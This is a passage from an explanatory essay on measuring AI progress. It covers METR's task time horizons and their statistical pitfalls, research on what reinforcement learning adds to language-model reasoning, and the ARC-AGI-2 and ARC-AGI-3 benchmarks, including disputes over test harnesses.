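Most work doesn't come with a list of steps, so a useful check on this arithmetic is to measure how success falls as ordinary tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which have tools and must divide up the work themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

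The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple model fits the results fairly well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If its 50 per cent horizon is $h$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Setting this to 0.8 gives

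$$t = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h$$

so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon.

On its original set of tasks, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. From that figure, the half-life model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Other models also fall short of the prediction. According to the forum post *tdko's shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, compared with a predicted 44. These agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than the half-life model predicts.

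### Where the gap comes from

Part of it comes from how METR fits its curves. Alexander Barry explains in a research note for METR (2026) that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that fitting these failures makes the curve too shallow. When Barry changed the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it never failed tasks under 15 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while its 50 per cent horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly applied a statistical penalty that made the curves shallower still.

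The human times are also very uncertain. Barry estimates that in one in five attempts by a skilled person, the time taken differs from the true time by more than a factor of about three. Before he adjusted for this, the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 10 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. After he adjusted, it was between 17 and 23 per cent, depending on the curve and on whether he included publicly available tasks. Statistical choices could therefore account for half the gap or more, though Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers.

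Alternatively, an agent may become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with an extra parameter, $\kappa$, which is 1 if the risk per minute is constant and lower if it declines. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, the predicted 80 per cent horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is much closer to 27. Hamilton suggests that people correct their mistakes better than the models do.

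This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But he was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a $\kappa$ similar to other models', because its unusually large gap had led him to expect a value closer to the human one.

The same curve can appear even if an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 37 minutes on half of all tasks and almost never fails the other half. It completes about 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks. At 289 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard tasks and completes nearly all the easy ones, so its success rate is about 50 per cent. Opus 4.5 has the same success rates at these two task lengths.

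Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. In the comments on his post, a METR researcher compares three estimates of the 80 per cent horizon for a model he thinks is Opus 4.5. Moss's statistical model gives 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random, while METR's own figure by then was 42 minutes. The 110-minute estimate is close to what a constant half-life would predict.

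*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the risk of failure declines within a task, but repeated attempts at the same task might. If the risk is constant, the chance that two attempts at a half-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at an equally difficult hour-long task succeeds. If the risk declines, the second half-hour of the long task is safer than the first, so success on the long task should be more likely than success on both short attempts.

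Zhao found no evidence of a decline in any model. For the five leading models on METR's original tasks, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested an increase, which could occur if mistakes made further mistakes more likely or if difficulty grew faster than the time people needed. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, but the data can't confirm either assumption. On METR's newer set of tasks, the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

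The time people need for a short task may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small change in success rate could therefore move an 80 per cent horizon a long way within that range, which includes Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes. So the gap is poor evidence of whether agents correct their own mistakes.

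### Longer tasks and larger steps

The newest horizons are even less certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the twelve-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5 to 66 hours. METR added Claude Mythos in May and gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for it.

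Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the limitations of horizons, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. We would expect this if a chain is only as good as the narrow skills in it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models can manage only much shorter tasks in those companies' own work, which is messier than a benchmark.

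In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The staff were acting as a verifier, which can only pick out good answers that already exist, so more attempts will hardly help if the chance of a good design is close to zero.

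Single steps have improved as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its 50 per cent horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although the tasks were too easy to give a precise figure. Using results up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted only that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Longer written reasoning can't explain the improvement, because the test didn't allow any.

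## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Much of the difference between the two comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers can run both models hundreds of times on the same problem and examine their internal workings, which they can't do with a pupil before and after a year of school.

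### From base model to reasoning model

In a common form of the training, which DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes a group of separate attempts at each problem, often eight. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The training program then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the score determines how strongly the program raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's tokens.

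Rewarding a right attempt makes everything in it more likely, which may include a pointless remark as well as a useful check. But if checking helps, sentences like "let me check that" will appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, while pointless remarks will appear about equally in both. Over many thousands of attempts, the model can learn to check its work even though nobody rewards checking directly.

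If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight 92 per cent of the time. So the training works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that training a base model directly in this way raised its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, from about 16 to over 70 per cent. Its solutions also became much longer.

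The main alternative to reinforcement learning is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning provides no such examples, so its gains may mean either that it creates a general ability to reason or that it teaches the model when and how to use abilities it already had. Nesov's idea that reinforcement learning might combine fast responses into slow reasoning is closer to the second explanation.

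### Four habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave two small models the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, you can subtract 25 from 30, add 3 and multiply by 4. Both models did poorly at first, but by the end Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

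The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote:

- **Verification** is checking a result.
- **Backtracking** is giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting** is choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, you might look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers.

Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. To test whether this explained the difference in improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on a few example solutions that contained the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every example reached a wrong answer, so it must have gained from the habits and not from the answers. Examples of the same length made of meaningless filler didn't help.

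A model can also learn the habits from ordinary text. The researchers made two collections of mathematical writing, one with many examples of the habits and one with hardly any, and trained a copy of Llama on each. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen and the second improved only a little.

These habits are methods, closely related to the weak methods that Newell and his colleagues programmed in the 1950s. The models picked them up from examples, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the ones that led to reward. In one experiment it strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two habits faded. This is what the amplification view would predict. However, the researchers trained only models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on one game, in which it helps to try things and check them. They also examined a Llama model with 70 billion parameters,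 which showed more of the habits than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

A model can backtrack without writing "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons without writing anything down. The model switched from one settled answer to another on 32 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and was more accurate on those questions than on the rest. In 72 per cent of the switches, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

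### Steering a base model

If a base model already has the abilities that a reasoning model uses, researchers should be able to bring them out without retraining it. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can change what the model does by adding another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting these vectors can control habits such as testing an example or expressing uncertainty.

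Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this technique to build hybrids in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, a classifier identifies what kind of reasoning step the reasoning model is taking, and the hybrid adds the steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. Each hybrid had only 5 to 15 vectors. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid used them on about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

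On average, these hybrids recovered 76 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. The average hides a large effect of size:

| Parameters | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics, first set | Competition mathematics, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

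On competition mathematics, steering recovered nearly all of the small models' gains but only about half of the large models'. The rest of the large models' gains might come from a new ability, or a dozen vectors might be too crude to bring out everything a large base model can do. Some of the recovery didn't depend on choosing the right kind of step, since hybrids that chose at random still recovered 20 to 28 per cent.

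The hybrid needs the reasoning model to determine when to use each vector. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model selects reasoning steps. This skill is the hardest for the amplification view to explain, but here the model seems to learn much of it through ordinary trial and error.

Hybrids based on distilled models recovered only 11 per cent, which suggests that imitating a stronger model teaches new kinds of step. But Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that distillation also builds on representations already in the base model. They took a steering vector from the activations of a base model with 8 billion parameters. Adding it to the distilled version made that model backtrack more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore already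 represented something relevant to backtracking, and distillation taught the model to act on it. They studied only one pair of models, and found that backtracking sometimes occurred without this signal.

### Many attempts at one problem

Another way to look for hidden abilities is to give the base model more attempts. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

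Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average scores are then:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve a problem that the trained model can't.

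In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, testing models with up to 32 billion parameters. With 128 attempts per problem, the largest base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version on one set of problems. When a trained model solved an AIME problem, its base model could almost always solve it too. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models find solutions more reliably but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning.

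Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and five of six AIME problems.

In the same study, a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. But its teacher, R1, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model. The reasoning that was new to the student may already have been present in that larger model.

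Two studies help to explain the lost problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes them to further training on problems that a model already solves fairly often. When the researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes ordinary training as making common solutions more reliable, which it distinguishes from keeping rare solutions and discovering new ones. Losing rare solutions matters in practice because repeated attempts and a verifier can turn them into solved problems.

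### Problems that the base model never solved

In some experiments, reinforcement learning has given a model new abilities as well as making its existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. The original was already a distilled model, so the training had many reasoning habits to build on.

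*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. These gains didn't show in the total score because the model lost even more problems than it gained. Part of the gain could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any training. Such luck can't explain why training on the hardest problems raised the total score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum produces gains beyond the base model.

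However, a model can solve a problem for the first time without a new kind of reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps models solve new problems by making them better at what they can already do, because gains in accuracy at each step compound over a long chain. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it will succeed 12 per cent of the time. The base model would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts, so we would have called the problem impossible for it, even though the trained model uses the same steps.

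Pass@k results are weak evidence for either side. If a base model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, the correct answer is of little use without a verifier to identify it, so it is a stretch to say that the model could already reason. But a model that starts to solve some problems it never solved before reinforcement learning hasn't necessarily gained a new general capacity, since more reliable steps can explain the change.

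### Learning to combine skills

A better test is to teach a model skills that it can't have encountered before and see whether it learns to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function reverses a word and another writes it twice, applying them in that order turns "cat" into "tac" and then "tactac". The model first learned each function separately, then had to predict the result of combined functions without seeing their definitions.

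Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. When the training included some problems with two functions, the model also improved on problems with three or more. Training it to imitate its own successful solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. A summary with the same title as the paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), says that allowing more attempts closed the gap between the base and trained models on single functions and nearly closed it on pairs, but not on longer combinations. Yuan and colleagues argue that results like Yue's hold only on tasks where the base model is already fairly good.

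Most surprisingly, a model that knew the basic skills for Countdown did better at it after learning to combine string functions, even though it had not practised combining steps in Countdown itself. This looks like far transfer, but the model may have learned to apply a familiar method to unfamiliar functions. It was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had presumably read a lot of computer code in which one function uses another's result.

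Other studies suggest that a model must already have learned how to combine skills before reinforcement learning can extend that ability. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. After the model had seen two-part worked examples, reinforcement learning taught it to handle chains of three to five. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, although it could do each part separately. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because Yuan's model could practise on pairs, while this one started with longer chains and may hardly ever have earned a reward.

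*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in more ordinary mathematics. Models often scored above 69 per cent on two skills after practising them separately, but did poorly on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practising the combined tasks does improve the separate skills.

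Larger models do benefit from practice at combining problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second used the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78 per cent, compared with 58 per cent.

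The new ability has uneven limits. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, analysed the structure of models' solutions in Countdown. Training helped models use more numbers than they had practised with and find arrangements they hadn't seen. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They continued to have trouble when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)), although a completely general ability to combine operations shouldn't depend on which side of the minus sign the brackets are on.

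### From mathematics to other subjects

If training on mathematics made a model better at reasoning in general, it should also help with medicine or programming. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most gained little outside mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained on worked solutions.

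They then trained copies of one base model with 14 billion parameters on the same mathematical problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another imitated a stronger model's solutions:

| Average score | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Other reasoning tasks | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 46% | 53% | 21% |

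(The paper prints the middle figure for other reasoning as 60 per cent, but its four scores average 51.)

The model gained 21 points outside mathematics, far more than people gain from chess lessons or memory training, but about two-thirds of that came from a planning benchmark, on which its score rose from 11 to 65 per cent. The benchmark's questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so random guessing would have beaten the base model. The base model was probably failing to give answers in a usable form, and the copy that imitated solutions improved just as much. On the other three benchmarks, reinforcement learning added 15 points in graduate science, 11 in programming and 3 in medicine. Graduate science involves a lot of calculation, while medical questions depend more on knowledge. So the gain seems to depend on how much a subject shares with mathematics, as Thorndike and Woodworth's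 theory would predict.

Huan and colleagues also compared the tokens each copy had become more likely to write. Reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. This may be why imitation damaged abilities the base model already had. The finding also fits Venhoff's account, in which reinforcement learning changes a few choices about what to do next.

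Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other subjects. These three subjects are common in the text that base models learn from. Logic puzzles and table reading are rarer there, and models improved substantially at them only with direct practice. If the training had created a general ability to reason, it should have helped with those tasks too.

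### A stock of methods or a general capacity?

Most of what models learn in these experiments seems to be methods and when to use them. A model learns to check its results, give up a bad approach, and work out one part of a problem before using it in the next. Some of this carries over to other subjects, as it must if the amplification view is right. Gick and Holyoak's students often had the right method in memory but needed a hint to use it. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce a model's need for such hints, at least in subjects that its earlier training data covered heavily.

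The evidence doesn't show that models have learned to choose well among methods in every subject. A model that could do so would come close to having the general capacity that the rival view describes. Venhoff and colleagues tested their hybrids only on mathematics, and Huan's smallest gain was in the subject least like mathematics. The stronger evidence is that learning to combine string functions helped with arithmetic, but it helped only when the model already knew the separate steps.

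A defender of the distinct-capacity view can also object that all these experiments start too late. A base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and might have acquired a general capacity before reinforcement learning began. Even if this training mostly arranges existing abilities, those abilities could be narrow or general. Gandhi's experiment with the two collections of text gives a partial answer, because the habits came from particular examples and were largely missing without them. Nobody has traced a base model's other abilities to their sources in the same way.

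These comparisons are also limited to models with at most 32 billion parameters. At that size, steering recovered only about half of the gain on competition mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

*OMEGA* includes problems that a model can't solve with the methods it has practised, so it has to find a different one. If general intelligence is a distinct capacity, it should make the most difference on these problems. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the practised problems, but accuracy on the problems that required a different method stayed close to zero in most cases.

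## Unfamiliar problems and learning on the job

A learner with only skills and methods should do worst on new problems and in new jobs. Much of any job consists of small tasks that nobody practises beforehand, yet most people cope. Language models are a good test case because they have a great many skills but, if Byrnes is right, lack the learning algorithm people have.

### A rule that three examples don't settle

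Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that knowing a lot would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In March 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in which the rules often combine several steps. People take about five minutes to solve one of these puzzles, compared with half a minute for the original puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

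*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle whose shapes a person might see as spaceships. Each ship has coloured particles inside it at the exhaust end. The rule moves them to the nose, so the ship gets longer in the direction it is flying. The solver has to notice from three examples that the particles are inside the ships and that each ship has a front and a back. Land's system got this puzzle wrong in all 29 attempts.

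Several rules can fit the same examples. If all the ships in the examples were flying left or right, a solver might conclude that particles move to the other end of their row. That rule would fail if the new grid contained a ship flying upwards. Solvers can check a rule against the examples, but as with casting out nines, some wrong answers pass. Solvers get two guesses at each puzzle, partly because some puzzles really are ambiguous.

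### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

A model can tackle these puzzles by writing a short program for a possible rule, running it on the example grids, comparing the results with the correct ones, and revising the program. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best systems of 2025 used similar loops. Google had reported a score of 31.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for its model Gemini 3 Pro. According to Land, a refinement system that the company Poetiq built around the same model scored 54.0 per cent.

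Johan Land, an independent researcher, raised the best verified score to 72.9 per cent in February 2026. His system depends more on variety than on revision. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) make up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle. In eight attempts the model reads the grids as text, in ten it gets a picture of them, and in eleven it writes a program. Land distorts the pictures slightly. Models did worse with perfect ones, possibly because they went back to comparing the grids cell by cell. For at least six test grids in the public puzzles, only the attempts that used pictures produced a correct answer.

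Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and ranks the two answers it rates most likely to be correct. A first choice earns two points, a second choice earns one, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

Land uses judges because on the hardest puzzles most attempts use the same wrong rule, so a vote would discard the rare right one. He first tried scoring each attempt on its logic, but a wrong rule can still be logical. Having judges compare all the attempts side by side solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote did. This partly answers the worry that a vote would reject an idea like the converging rays. But seven grids is only 4 per cent, so most of the system's lead over single models probably came from having many different attempts to choose from.

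Asking models to improve their earlier answers or telling them which steps to follow lowered the score. Both made the attempts more alike, so fewer of them hit on an unusual rule. His own run on the public puzzles did include some revision, since models that wrote programs could run and correct them. The official run used a setting that prevented this. His run scored 76.1 per cent and the official run 72.9 per cent, but the puzzles were different and the connection to GPT-5.2 often failed, so we can't tell from these scores how much running and correcting the programs helped.

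The amplification view can explain this system fairly easily, since variety and selection are methods and Land's harness contained no knowledge of any particular rule. But a model still had to find each rule in one of the attempts, or a judge had to find it by combining several, and the harness doesn't explain how they did so.

Single models soon overtook it. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, suspects practice accounts for some of this progress. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the reasoning that worked. After a few million such puzzles, a new one will resemble something the model has practised. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, it sent the grids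 as numbers and never mentioned colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

Human reasoning depends partly on knowledge of the subject. The students who failed Wason's card problem solved the same problem when it was about beer drinkers, a subject they knew. The foundation therefore overstates the contrast when it concludes that a model's ability to reason is tied to what it knows about a subject, whereas human reasoning is not.

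### Games that come without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces puzzles with 135 small video games, and nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts of a mechanism. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

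The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. The first level is easy and shows what the controls do. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected any level after the first that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score rewards players for learning from few actions. If people who finish a level typically need $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, the AI earns

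$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as people therefore earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people scores 40 per cent, and one that takes twice as many actions over them scores 10 per cent.

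The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A model can complete some levels and still score that low. Testers stop an AI when it has used five times as many actions as people need. A model that cleared only the first of five levels, just before the limit, would score 0.27 per cent for the game.

When the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates, from records of people playing the 25 public games, that the average tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had a reason to stress this because it was defending its own model's low score, but the average person is still well short of 100 per cent.

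### Memory, method and the harness

By July the record had risen to 7.8 per cent, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and then to 30.2 per cent, set by Claude Opus 5. OpenAI thought the test harness was lowering its model's score. After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When this history grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

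OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised the older part of the record instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much. Its weights did not change, and neither setting contained any advice about games.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on 55 games that the developers had not seen. The standard harness lets every model carry forward notes that it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

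| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is therefore 62.7 per cent, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Even so, the score rose eightfold on the same kind of harness in about two months. In the top row of the table, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the adapter's advantage may come from keeping a better record of earlier moves.

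The Next Web argues that the 99.9 per cent was achieved by an assembled system, not by the model that OpenAI sells. That is true, but people also use working memory when they play these games, and their scores aren't reduced for it. Someone who forgot their own thinking after every move would do much worse. The Provider Adapter is therefore arguably the better test for a comparison with people.

A harness that tells the model how to play would spoil the comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts only general settings that any customer can use, not harnesses made for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format.

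Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses from three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at zero on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers started from, so the method apparently carried over to one new game, although the foundation takes the result to show that hand-built methods don't carry over. Learning statistics likewise helped Fong and Nisbett's students with some new subjects more than with others.

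Memory and tools were not enough with every model. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code scored only 5.2 per cent on the public games in May 2026. A team including Elad Sarafian and Gal Kaplun reported 38.1 per cent that month with six agents in fixed roles. The agents wrote a program to imitate each game and corrected it as they played. The two entries may have used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much dividing the work into roles helped.

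Astra needed less direction. In another experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In the maze game, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for fighting guards, predicting the patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened on screen. Even without these tools, it wrote notes on games in a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two parts of a mechanism.

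In Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle, researchers had decided what counted as a step and written out the strategy, but here Astra divided up the problem, chose what to write down and checked its own guesses. Most of the method therefore came from the model, and the Provider Adapter added something close to what people in this dispute call focus. Both results support the amplification view. But a defender of a distinct capacity can say that a model which works out the rules of an unexplained game has acquired that capacity.

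The boundary between model and harness also moves, because a method that starts in the harness can later be trained into the model. The foundation's paper explains that researchers first got models to reason step by step by adding instructions in the harness. OpenAI later trained its models to reason this way.

### Are the games new enough?

Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. Before the benchmark's launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The foundation thought people would remain more efficient even if an AI finished every game. A learner with only skills and methods was supposed to need much more practice than people.

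The score counts a system's actions but not how much it computes between them. Running Astra on the 55 games cost about $340 a game, while the people in the study earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Extra computation can replace experience, because a player with a good model of the game can try out moves in the model first. We would expect this from Branwen's account of intelligence as a search with more or less computing power.

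The games may also be less new than they look. The designers tested novelty by comparing programs that solve the games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test ensures that the games differ from one another, but each can still combine familiar parts, such as mazes and guards. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, so ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

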